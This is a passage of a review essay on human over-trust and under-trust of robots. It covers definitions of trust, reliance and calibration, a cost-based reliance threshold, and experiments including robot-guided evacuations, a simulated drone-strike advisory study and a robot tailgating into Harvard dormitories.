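# Over-trust and under-trust of robots, and whether assurance is a better concept than trust

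## What it means to rely on a robot too much or too little

People over-trust a robot when they expect more of it than it can do, and under-trust it when they expect less. Either misjudgment can lead them to leave the wrong tasks to the robot or to step in at the wrong moments. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began studying the problem in the 1980s, mostly in autopilots and factory automation, and roboticists adopted their terms.

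People sometimes go along with a robot that is wrong. Salem and colleagues had a robot behave erratically in front of people and then make odd requests of them. The participants did most of what it asked, even when this damaged property or leaked information. *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) describes this experiment alongside one by Robinette and colleagues, in which people in a staged emergency tended to follow a faulty robot instead of the exit signs.

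People also override robots that are right. The California DMV's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018), a form that the manufacturer fills in, records a crash in Mountain View, California, on October 19, 2018. A self-driving Waymo test car was travelling at about 21 miles per hour along El Camino Real when a car on its left began to change into its lane to get around a box truck. Waymo's test driver took manual control and started to move right, but a motorcycle doing about 28 miles per hour had just entered the right-hand lane to overtake. The two vehicles collided, and the rider went to hospital. In Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), the company's chief executive wrote that the software had been tracking both the car and the motorcycle, and that in simulation it would have avoided the crash by slowing down and shifting slightly within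 its own lane. This result should be treated with some caution because Waymo was simulating its own product.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

By Waymo's account, the driver in the Mountain View takeover had a split second and reacted to what he took for an imminent collision. He might have trusted the software completely a minute earlier, so the takeover doesn't show what he thought of the car. The field uses separate words for what people think of a machine and what they do with it because the two can differ.

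The most widely used definition of trust comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. Applied to robots, trust is a person's attitude that a robot will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Earlier writers had used the word for an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See distinguished these using a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of acting on the robot's output or leaving a task to it.

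Distinguishing trust from reliance matters because reliance also depends on other things, such as workload and people's confidence in their own skill. A researcher who treats every act of reliance as trust will attribute to trust effects that come from a heavy workload.

Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the robot. It is how far the robot deserves to be relied on for a given task in given conditions. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, treating trust as a variable on the human side and trustworthiness as a property of the system that depends on context. The paper also covers bystanders, who never chose to use the robot but still have to judge whether to stand near it.

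Any of these can occur without the others. According to Lee and See, an operator may trust a machine and still not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on, or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Salem's participants relied on the robot without trusting it much. Its erratic behaviour changed how reliable and trustworthy they thought it was (presumably for the worse), but had no effect on whether they did as it asked. Aroyo and colleagues classify that experiment as overtrust, but by Lee and See's definitions it looks more like over-reliance, a fault in behaviour that the participants' opinions of the robot do not explain.

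Telling over-trust from sound trust requires knowing what the robot can do as well as what the worker believes. *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* gives the example of an assembly-line worker who believes that the robot beside them can sense people and will not hit them. If the manufacturer never built that feature in, the worker over-trusts the robot and may get hurt. The same belief is correct if the robot does have the feature, and a colleague who keeps well clear of it then trusts it too little.

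Not everyone accepts this vocabulary. Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette (2020), in *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that many studies of robots use Lee and See's definition of trust, but that there is little agreement on any single definition. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, ask whether people trust robots at all or only rely on them.

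### Misuse and disuse

The standard terms for relying on automation too much or too little are misuse and disuse. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), defined use as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use, and they attributed much of it to false alarms. They also defined abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on the people still doing it. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so the operator is not always to blame.

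Lee and See illustrate relying too much and too little with examples of automation other than robots. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation.

If Waymo's simulation is right, the override itself caused the motorcyclist's injury in Mountain View, so relying on a robot too little can reduce safety as well as efficiency. At least in terms of behaviour, the case is a counterexample to the claim in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) that, roughly, over-trust reduces safety while under-trust reduces only efficiency.

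Misuse and disuse can have causes other than over-trust and under-trust. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* identifies three causes. Operators may misjudge how well the machine or the person would do, they may fail to notice that they can choose between automatic and manual operation, or they may know which option has the better expected outcome and still pick the other. Correcting their trust would not fix the last two. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues nevertheless define misuse as the result of over-trust and disuse as the result of under-trust, which builds a cause into the definition of each error.

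### When relying on a robot is the right decision

In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) define over-trust and under-trust in terms of probability. A user over-trusts a robot if they overestimate the probability that it will succeed at a task, and under-trusts it if they underestimate that probability. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (Perkins, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2021) uses the same definition in a simulated search-and-rescue game, where a player decides each round whether to accept a robot's findings without seeing them first.

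Okamura and Yamada's definition leaves out the loss a failure would cause. Wagner and colleagues, quoted by Aroyo and colleagues, say that a person over-trusts a robot by underestimating the chance of a failure, the loss it would cause, or both. For example, a parent might know exactly how often a child's exoskeleton fails but wrongly believe that a fall would be harmless. That parent over-trusts the exoskeleton by Wagner's definition but not by Okamura and Yamada's.

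Even a user who knows *p* exactly still has to decide what to do. The decision depends on how good the person is at the task, on what a failure costs, and on what it costs the person to do the work. Suppose the person working alone succeeds with probability *q*, a failure costs *L* whoever is responsible for it, and doing the task oneself costs *c* in time and effort. Relying on the robot then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*. Doing the task oneself has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*L* + *c*. The robot is the cheaper choice when

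*p* > *q* − *c*/*L*.

The right-hand side is the reliance threshold. Because *c*/*L* is positive, the threshold is below *q*, so a person can be right to hand a task to a robot that is worse at it than they are. How much worse the robot can be depends on the stakes. The table uses a person with *q* = 0.95 and *c* = $20, and a robot with *p* = 0.94.

| Cost of a failure | Threshold | Expected cost of relying | Expected cost of doing it oneself | Better choice |
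|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.93 | $60 | $70 | Rely |
| $2,000 | 0.94 | $120 | $120 | No difference |
| $10,000 | 0.948 | $600 | $520 | Do it oneself |

The robot and the person are the same in each row. At $1,000 the person should rely on the robot even though they are better at the task, and at $10,000 they should not. So even someone who correctly rates the robot at 0.94 cannot tell from that number alone whether to rely on it.

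A wrong estimate can also lead to the right action, because the error does harm only when it puts the user on the wrong side of the threshold. At $1,000, a user who thinks the robot succeeds 99 percent of the time over-trusts it, and one who thinks it succeeds 93.5 percent of the time under-trusts it, but both rightly rely on it.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) reasoned in the same way in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, which gave an expected-value rule for assigning a failure-detection task to a person or a machine. The rule uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the benefit or harm of each outcome, and how common failures are. For software advisers, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) derived essentially the same threshold in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*. A correct decision earns 1 and a mistake loses *β*, so the gap between success and failure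 is 1 + *β*, which corresponds to *L*. In one of their examples, *β* is 1, doing the work oneself subtracts 0.5, and the person never makes a mistake. The threshold is then 0.75, so even this person should accept a recommendation with a three-in-four chance of being right, because checking it takes too much effort to be worthwhile.

That result assumes, as Bansal and colleagues state, that the person is equally accurate on every case, acts rationally, and can take the machine's confidence at face value. A robot's failures may also cost more than a person's. If the robot in the table did $1,500 of damage when it failed and the person only $1,000, relying on the robot would cost $90 on average and not relying on it $70, which would reverse the result in the first row. The threshold is best used to see which facts matter. Using it as an operating rule would require knowing *p*, *q* and both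 losses for the particular job.

It does expose a weakness in Okamura and Yamada's second definition. Because a user's estimate of *p* is hard to measure, Okamura and Yamada infer it from the user's choices. If the user leaves the task to the machine, they assume the user thinks the machine is better, and if the machine is in fact worse, they count this as over-trust. That works when doing the task takes the user no effort. But the person in the $1,000 row knows that the robot is slightly worse and relies on it anyway, for a good reason, and under this method that would count as over-trust.

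Some research on software advisers defines over-reliance and under-reliance by results rather than probabilities. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. This is easy to score, and it suits tasks in which an attentive person could tell good advice from bad, but it is harsh on people who could not. In the $1,000 row, relying every time is the best available policy, even though the robot will fail about six times in a hundred. Each of those failures counts as over-reliance when judged by results, but not when judged by the threshold. Similarly, the Waymo driver's override turned out badly, but whether it was a bad decision depends on how often the car copes with a sudden merge and how often its drivers do, and a single crash is not enough to estimate either rate.

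### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Because *p* is rarely a single fixed number, Lee and See judge trust by three properties, not just by whether it is correct on average. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust applies to particular functions of the machine at particular moments, or to the whole machine all the time.

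Okamura and Yamada's drone shows why calibration is not enough. Their participants used a simulated drone to look for potholes and chose at each checkpoint between its automatic inspection and their own eyes. The automatic inspection was right 90 percent of the time in good weather and 50 percent in bad. The experimenters designed the images so that people would succeed more than 75 percent of the time; call it 75. Now imagine a user who meets good and bad weather equally often and always puts the drone at 70 percent. On average that estimate is perfect. It is also useless, because 70 is below 75, so the user inspects everything by hand and gets 75 percent right. A user whose trust rose and fell with the weather would use the drone on clear days and their own eyes on bad ones, and would get 82.5 percent right. (This ignores the cost of effort, which would favour the drone a little more.)

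The imaginary user lacks resolution and what Lee and See call temporal specificity, meaning trust that follows the machine's capability from moment to moment. Functional specificity means trust that matches the capability of each of the machine's parts and modes. Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, describe a factory robot that puts 90 percent of its items in the right place but cannot sense whether a person is in its workspace. A worker who has watched it all week has good reason to trust it to place items. But if the worker starts to trust the robot as a whole, they may step in front of the arm. Their other example is a partly automated vehicle trained mostly on highways, which may need no help there but do worse on city streets.

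Sanneman and Shah point out that a driver will never meet every situation a vehicle might face, so an overall figure, such as the number of miles between failures, is still a useful starting point for unfamiliar situations. This is sensible, but a figure collected mostly on highways would be a poor guide in town.

None of this means that people should trust robots as much as possible. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of over-trust, though their survey was about facial recognition and biometric payment rather than robots. The answer could equally be a fair judgement of a very good system, and researchers cannot tell which from a questionnaire about attitudes. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, also about software, acknowledges that to assess calibration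 directly, researchers must compare users' trust with independent evidence of how the system performs.

Some argue that engineers and regulators should aim for assurance instead of trust. Assurance means giving evidence and argument that a robot is fit for a stated use, often in a structured document called an assurance case. Others reply that designers must still attend to trust, because people will keep forming attitudes towards robots and acting on those attitudes whatever the evidence shows.

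## Why people follow robots that are wrong

Much of the later work on over-trust in robots builds on a staged-fire experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot out of a building after watching it make mistakes. According to Georgia Tech's press release, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, volunteers, most of them college students, followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. Nobody had told them that there would be a fire, or that a hidden researcher was steering the robot.

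In the main experiment, the robot went straight to the conference room for 13 of the 26 participants, but for the other 13 it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The experimenters then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing with its arms to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs on it.

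This result is a little less alarming than it sounds, because the robot correctly pointed to a real exit during the fire, away from a smoke-filled hallway. As Gizmodo noted at the time, people might reasonably have thought it was leading them away from the flames. Surprisingly, the robot's earlier mistakes made no difference. But everyone in both groups followed it, so the experiment could not have detected a modest loss of trust.

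Robinette and colleagues then tested 16 more people under three harsher conditions. In two of them, the robot broke down and an experimenter told the participant so. In the third, it pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. The group sizes come from Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, and the totals from an interview with Robinette in R&D World, *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016). Gizmodo reported the counts for the dark room, and the row for the breakdowns is the totals minus those counts.

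| What the robot did | People | Followed it | Waited beside it | Left by the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided well, then pointed to the back exit | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided badly, then pointed to the back exit | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Broke down (two conditions) | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed to a dark, blocked room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All conditions | 42 | 37 | 2 | 3 |

*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) gives a slightly different count. Of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail, 27 followed it or stood by it, which leaves two, rather than three, who used the marked exit.

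Only the dark room tested whether people would follow a robot into danger, and only six people faced it, too few to estimate how common this is. Two squeezed past a couch and went in. Two more stood in the smoke with the robot until the researchers fetched them, which would also have been unsafe in a real fire. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

People's readiness to follow a robot to an unfamiliar exit seems robust. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a smoke alarm went off unannounced, and about 95 percent of the 112 participants let a robot lead them to a distant exit that they knew less well.

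### Random advice in a simulated drone war

A larger body of evidence comes from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), in which participants played a drone operator advised by a robot. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol, and had to say which symbol it had carried and how sure they were. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

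The experimenters had reminded participants that mistakes could mean the deaths of children. The robot had introduced itself as fallible and stressed that the decisions were theirs. No one learned whether they or the robot had been right.

In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a life-sized humanoid robot, either in the room with them or projected onto a screen. Their first answers were correct 72.1 percent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3 percent of their identifications, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent, little better than chance. They also went against their original judgement on whether to kill in 61.9 percent of those cases. When the robot agreed, they almost always kept their first answer.

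The second experiment ran online with 423 people and three kinds of virtual robot. Participants deferred to the robot even more often, in 67.3 percent of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 percent to 41.3 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

In the second experiment, people on average rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Changing an answer had no penalty, so according to the reliance threshold, anyone who believed the robot was better should have switched to its answer. Their mistake was believing that the robot was better, which makes this over-trust in the strict sense as well as over-reliance.

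Participants would have found it hard to work out that the robot was faulty, though Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might have done so because it disagreed with them half the time. A good robot that is right nine times in ten, and whose errors have nothing to do with the person's, would still disagree in about four of 12 rounds with someone who is right 72 percent of the time. The random robot disagreed in about six. Two extra disagreements are weak evidence, especially for people who rated their confidence in their own first answers at about 55 out of 100. But the participants had no good reason to rate the robot so highly to begin with.

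### Trust after a run of successes

People have a much better reason to trust a robot that has worked well for weeks, but that trust can also be misplaced. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) asked 110 people to imagine going on a 28-day safari while a robot at home fed their cat. Every day they chose between a trip into the jungle, with a video and interesting facts, and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the feeding and call for help if it had failed. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks. In the fourth it failed on three days in a row, and anyone who went into the jungle on all three lost the cat.

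| | Average trust (0 to 10) | Average checks per week |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trip | 5.0 | – |
| Week 1 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| Week 2 | 7.5 | 2.6 |
| Week 3 | 7.8 | 2.3 |
| Week 4 (robot fails) | 3.4 | 2.6 |

Sixty-four of the 110 cats died. The participants knew that the cat could survive for two and a half days without food, so checking every second day, or three to four times a week, would have caught any breakdown in time, however reliable the robot was. The average participant started close to this rate but then checked less often, as each uneventful day made the next check seem less worthwhile.

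Warnings at the start did little to stop trust from rising. Before the trip, some participants watched a video of the robot botching a meal, while others saw it succeed. Initial trust was 3.5 after the bad demonstration and 6.5 after the good one, but a week later it was 6.8 and 7.6. Customer reviews, good or bad, had even less effect. Neither the video nor the reviews made a statistically significant difference to how often people checked or how many cats died.

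The cat was imaginary, though pet owners did not do significantly better than other participants. A more serious problem is that every participant saw the same three weeks of success. There was no comparison group whose robot failed early, so some of the drop in checking could be due to boredom with the drive, which Ullrich and colleagues had deliberately made tedious. Boredom would not explain why the trust ratings also rose.

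### The robot at the dormitory door

Unlike the participants in the experiments so far, the students in *Piggybacking Robots* (2017) had not agreed to take part in a study. On their way into two Harvard dormitories, they met a small wheeled robot, driven by a hidden operator, that asked them to let it through a door that opened only with a resident's card. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues recorded who helped, and only then told people about the study and interviewed those who were willing.

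Only 3 of 16 people on their own let the robot in, compared with 10 of 14 groups. The researchers then disguised the robot as a courier for Robot Grub, a made-up delivery company, and gave it a box of cookies to carry. This time, 16 of 21 individuals and 8 of 10 groups let it in.

In 15 of the 72 encounters, somebody mentioned that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and people still helped it through the door in 13 of those cases. Harvard had received several bomb threats in the previous four years, so the idea was not far-fetched. But the researchers counted both fears that people voiced on the spot and fears that came up when an interviewer asked about concerns, so in some of the 13 cases, people may not have thought of a bomb until the interview.

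Booth and colleagues classify every successful entry as over-trust, which seems too broad. A student who holds a door open is not leaving any task to the robot, and may have no view about what it can do. One participant admitted that she let it in only to share the video on Snapchat. People also readily hold doors for other people. Booth and colleagues cite a government report from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The dormitory experiment shows that a robot can exploit good manners, which matters for security, but it is weaker evidence of what people believe robots can do.

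### Which causes the evidence supports

**Uncertainty about one's own judgement** is the explanation with the most direct support. In Holbrook's first experiment, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, while those who switched had rated it at 49. In the second experiment, the averages were 67 and 50. In the first experiment, people who switched were no more confident afterwards than before, so they seem to have deferred without being convinced. However, the experimenters did not vary how hard the images were, so the link between low confidence and switching is a correlation.

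**A lack of feedback** is a plausible cause, but the experimental evidence is mixed. Holbrook and colleagues withheld feedback from everyone, so their results can't show how much difference it would have made. In the cat experiment, trust fell from 7.8 to 3.4 after the robot visibly failed. But at Georgia Tech, people followed the robot even though they had watched it fail a few minutes earlier, and most said they had noticed the failure.

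These results can be reconciled if feedback works when the failure is obvious and occurs during the task in question. Participants at Georgia Tech may not have thought that getting lost on the way to a meeting said anything about evacuating a building. According to the university, they began to question the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. A small experiment in a university library, reported in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022), fits this explanation. Students followed a robot that, in some trials, ended up bumping against a closed emergency exit. All three people who saw this concluded that the robot was malfunctioning, and one ran back to report it.

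People who rated the robot as **more intelligent** deferred to it more often in both of Holbrook's experiments. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were at least partly persuaded by the robot's competence, and were not just conforming. But participants rated the robot after the task, and people who have just deferred to a robot for 12 rounds have a motive to call it intelligent. Similarly, 81 percent of participants at Georgia Tech said that following the robot meant they trusted it, and Wagner and colleagues think they were working backwards from what they had done.

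The Georgia Tech researchers guessed that their robot had become an **"authority figure"** under the pressure of the emergency. Booth and colleagues report that several participants in that experiment mentioned the lit-up sign on the robot as a reason for following it. The cookie disguise at Harvard also had a large effect, but it gave the robot a purpose as well as an air of legitimacy, and students who met the plain robot often said they couldn't tell what it was for. In the experiment by Salem and colleagues with the erratic robot, 27 of 40 people poured orange juice onto a plant when the robot asked them to, but Washburn and colleagues report that none of the 40 gave the robot's authority as a reason. People are not always good at explaining why they obeyed, so this evidence against authority is not decisive, but a recognisable job seems to be at least as good an explanation.

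**Time pressure** can't be necessary for people to follow a robot that is wrong. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time for each image, and nobody rushed the students at Harvard or the imaginary tourists. In the Georgia Tech group's simulated mazes, framing the task as a timed escape made people quicker to abandon a bad guide.

An emergency might still lead people to follow a robot that is wrong by narrowing what they notice. Many of the Georgia Tech participants did not see the exit sign and concentrated almost entirely on the robot. Wagner and colleagues concede that these people may not have trusted it in any meaningful sense, because they did not realise they had a choice. Washburn and colleagues tested the same idea in their library, without an emergency. Their robot stopped beside an emergency exit, and they later asked participants whether they had seen the door. Six of 14 individuals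 or groups had noticed the door when the robot communicated only in beeps, compared with none of 6 when it spoke. These numbers are so small that the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, an engaging guide robot could make people worse at finding their own way out.

**Physical presence** made no detectable difference in Holbrook's first experiment, where people deferred to a projected robot about as much as to one in the room. In an older study by Bainbridge and colleagues, presence did matter. People threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the same robot told them over video. Perhaps presence matters more for odd requests, where refusing feels rude, than for advice about an image. Holbrook and colleagues suggest instead that their robot was so human-like on screen that its physical presence added little.

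**Human-like appearance** had only a small effect. In Holbrook's second experiment, people whose robot disagreed with them changed their identifications in 67.9 percent of cases when it was an expressive humanoid, and in 68.9 percent when it was a plain machine with a camera that talked in the same way. The figure was 65.1 percent for an identical machine that reacted to nothing and displayed its verdicts as text. The talking machine did as well as the humanoid, so if anything conversation mattered rather than the body.

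The robots at Georgia Tech and Harvard didn't look much like people, so a human-like appearance can't explain most of the deference in these experiments. Aroyo and colleagues argue that people trust human-like robots differently from how they trust a factory arm. That may be true for social tasks, such as judging someone's intentions, where a face suggests a relevant skill.

### Trust in the robot, or in the people behind it

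People who volunteer for an experiment generally assume that the researchers will keep them safe. Several of the Georgia Tech participants dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others said they had seen and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Wagner reports that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism. On this view, they were trusting the university rather than the robot, and would have followed any moving object with an arrow on it.

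Washburn and colleagues also worry that volunteering for a robot experiment may make participants unusually compliant before they meet the robot, because people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a bigger one. They cite a study in which housewives who had answered a telephone survey were twice as likely to let a team of men into their homes to go through their household products.

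The Harvard study partly answers this objection, because the students did not know experimenters were involved. But the students may still have trusted the building to be safe. The dormitories had guards on duty, and Booth and colleagues suggest that residents worried about a bomb may have assumed somebody else would deal with it.

Holbrook's participants seem to have taken their task seriously. They were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which would be odd if they saw the task as a meaningless game. But they may have thought highly of the robot because they assumed researchers would not supply a useless one.

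Washburn and colleagues present their library experiment as a case in which people did not over-trust a robot. It led participants to a door marked as an emergency exit with an alarm, and nobody opened the door, even when the robot waited there for a full minute. But the robot only beeped, and most people didn't know this was a request to open the door. The result is therefore weak evidence that volunteers don't simply do whatever an experiment seems to demand.

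The objection is therefore partly right. To separate trust in a robot from trust in whoever provided it, researchers would have to vary who vouches for the robot while keeping its behaviour the same. None of these experiments did that, so they are better evidence of over-reliance than of over-trust.

The distinction may matter less for safety than it seems. Robots outside the laboratory also have somebody behind them, such as an employer, a hospital or a carmaker. A warehouse worker who steps in front of a machine because "they must have tested it" is in as much danger as one who does so because the machine seems clever. But the remedy differs, because making the robot look less clever would do little for the first worker, who needs to know whether anyone tested it, and for what.

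People may also follow a robot without making any judgement about it. Reyes-Cruz, Reeves and colleagues (2026) studied how people let a robot guide them, and describe this as a social activity with a sequence of phases, the first of which is starting to follow. They did not test whether people would follow a robot that was wrong. But if following is a routine that people fall into, stopping takes a deliberate decision, which someone in a smoky corridor might never make.

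The robots in the older experiments were also limited in what they could say. The one at Harvard had a handful of set phrases, and Holbrook's humanoid picked its reactions from a prepared list. A robot running on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can answer a doubtful user's questions and give reasons for its advice, including bad reasons that sound convincing. In Holbrook's results, scripted conversation had an effect of about three percentage points, and there is no reason to assume the effect would stay that small for a robot that can argue.

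## Why people reject or override robots that work

Before their study in which everyone followed a robot through smoke, Robinette, Wagner and Howard had found nearly the opposite with robots on a screen. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2015) describes two online experiments in which people had to find the only exit from an office-like maze. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them, and after each round they answered questions about whether they had trusted it.

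Some participants got a robot that went straight to the exit in about 30 seconds. Others got one that wandered and took about 90 seconds, or one that headed for a corner with no exit and stopped there. The robot behaved the same way in both rounds, though participants didn't know it would. In the first experiment, they could earn a $1 bonus, which began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. In the second, the researchers asked them to act as if in a real emergency and said they would "survive" only if they got out in time, which meant within 60 seconds.

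The results for the second round cover only the 90 people in each experiment who had used the robot in the first.

| What was at stake | How the robot did | People | Used it again | Said they trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Guided well | 30 | 83% | 80% |
| Bonus | Failed | 60 | 70% | 40% |
| "Survival" | Guided well | 30 | 97% | 90% |
| "Survival" | Failed | 60 | 50% | 35% |

After one failure, the share of people who said they trusted the robot fell by 53 percentage points in both experiments. In the emergency version, half of them also stopped using it. In the bonus version, most people kept using it, and the gap between the good and bad robots was small enough to be due to chance. Some who kept using a bad robot they didn't trust said they were curious. How the robot failed made no detectable difference, though with 30 people per group, the experiments could have missed a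 modest one.

The correlation between reported trust and use of the robot was highest in the second round of the emergency version, at 0.745, where 1 would mean that everyone who trusted the robot used it and nobody else did. In the same round of the bonus version, it was 0.422. Even the higher figure may overstate how well reported trust predicts use, because people reported their trust after choosing whether to use the robot and seeing the result.

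These experiments are often better evidence of how quickly people give up on a robot than of under-reliance. The bad robot was just as bad the second time, so people were right to stop using it. The clearer cases of under-reliance are the five people in the bonus version, and one in the emergency version, who stopped using a robot that had just guided them perfectly. Three of the five had no complaint about it and wanted to try the maze themselves. Even their choice may have been reasonable, if they enjoyed the maze and valued that more than part of a $1 bonus.

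### Why the mazes and the smoke gave different results

Chance probably doesn't explain the conflict. If half of all people gave up on a robot after one failure, the probability that all 13 people who had seen the Georgia Tech robot fail would still follow it through smoke would be about one in 8,000. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), the journal version of the maze study, acknowledges the conflict but does not resolve it. It suggests that the danger in the emergency maze focused people on getting out quickly, which might explain why they were less compliant than participants in experiments with odd requests. But everyone complied in the smoke experiment, where the danger was more vivid.

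**Simulation** could make people more sceptical of a robot than they would be if it were physically beside them. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* compares a physical evacuation with a virtual-reality copy and reports that people's exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot closely matched. This is evidence that simulation alone doesn't explain the difference. However, a browser game played at home is less immersive than virtual reality, and a match in exit choices doesn't show whether people forgive failures equally in both settings.

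The pilot runs of the mazes provide better evidence. In one, the robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Robinette and colleagues discarded this failure and three others because participants took too long to recognise them or never did. So people can be just as slow to abandon a bad guide on a screen, and the halving in the emergency version applies to failures that the researchers chose because they were easy to notice.

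The experiments also differed in how much time people had to deliberate. Maze participants chose on a separate screen before the round began, while people in the corridor had to decide with an alarm sounding. No single experiment varied how long people had to think, but time alone can't be enough to stop people deferring, because Holbrook's participants had plenty of it and still deferred.

**A visible alternative** seems more important. The maze program asked people whether they wanted the robot, after telling them that about half of those who went without it survived. Nobody asked the people in the smoke, and many of them never noticed the exit sign. The robot's failure was also more relevant in the maze, because it happened during the same task. Both differences probably mattered, but separating their effects would take a new experiment, such as stopping people at the conference-room door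 and asking which way they want to go.

### Failures at the start

Someone who knows nothing about a robot has good reason to take its first failure seriously. A simple estimate of a success rate from a short record is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of attempts plus two. After a single failed attempt, the estimate is one in three, which is worse than the even odds of getting out of the emergency maze alone, so it makes sense to stop using the robot. If the same failure comes after nine successes, the estimate is 10 in 12, and the person should keep using it.

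A robot that fails once and then succeeds nine times also ends up with an estimated success rate of ten in 12. But a person who gives up after the first attempt never sees the nine successes, so a sensible reaction to an early failure can turn into lasting under-reliance on a good robot.

*Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) studied the timing of failures. Participants operated a robot through difficult scenarios and could switch between autonomy modes. The robot became unreliable for part of the run, and the researchers varied which part. These lapses changed how much people trusted the robot and how often and when they switched modes. Early lapses led to different behaviour from middle or late ones.

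Trust in that experiment also depended more on what participants did themselves than on how the robot performed. If that holds more widely, operators who are unhappy with their own driving may trust a robot less even when it did nothing wrong.

In a follow-up, *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) pointed out that researchers usually ask about trust only after a run is over. This hides changes during the run and gives extra weight to the parts people remember best, typically the beginning and the end. A robot that fails early and then recovers could get a respectable trust score even if its operator spent much of the run driving by hand.

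An early failure does less lasting harm to trust when people keep using the robot. In the cat-feeding experiment, most of the distrust caused by a bad demonstration had disappeared after a week of successful feeding.

### Holding machines to a higher standard

People may also reject a good robot because they expect machines to be perfect and forgive them less readily than they forgive people. The best-known evidence comes from software. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether to tie their pay to the forecasts of a statistical model or to those of a person, who was sometimes the participant. Some of the studies used forecasts of how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the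 human forecaster.

Unlike dropping the bad robot in the maze, this is under-reliance in the strict sense, because the model was more accurate. The maze experiments can't show whether people are equally harsh on robots, because nobody had a human guide who made the same mistakes. Across the two experiments, 12 people did stay with a failing robot because they thought it would do better next time.

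*Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping* (Chang, Torres and Stuart, 2025) found that trust in a wearable robot can recover quickly. Nine people wore a motorised gripper that they believed responded to their voice, but a researcher was secretly controlling it with buttons. Each person moved 81 foam blocks in sets of nine. During the middle third of the experiment, the gripper stopped before fully closing in four of every nine grasps, and the wearer had to finish the grasp by bending their wrist back.

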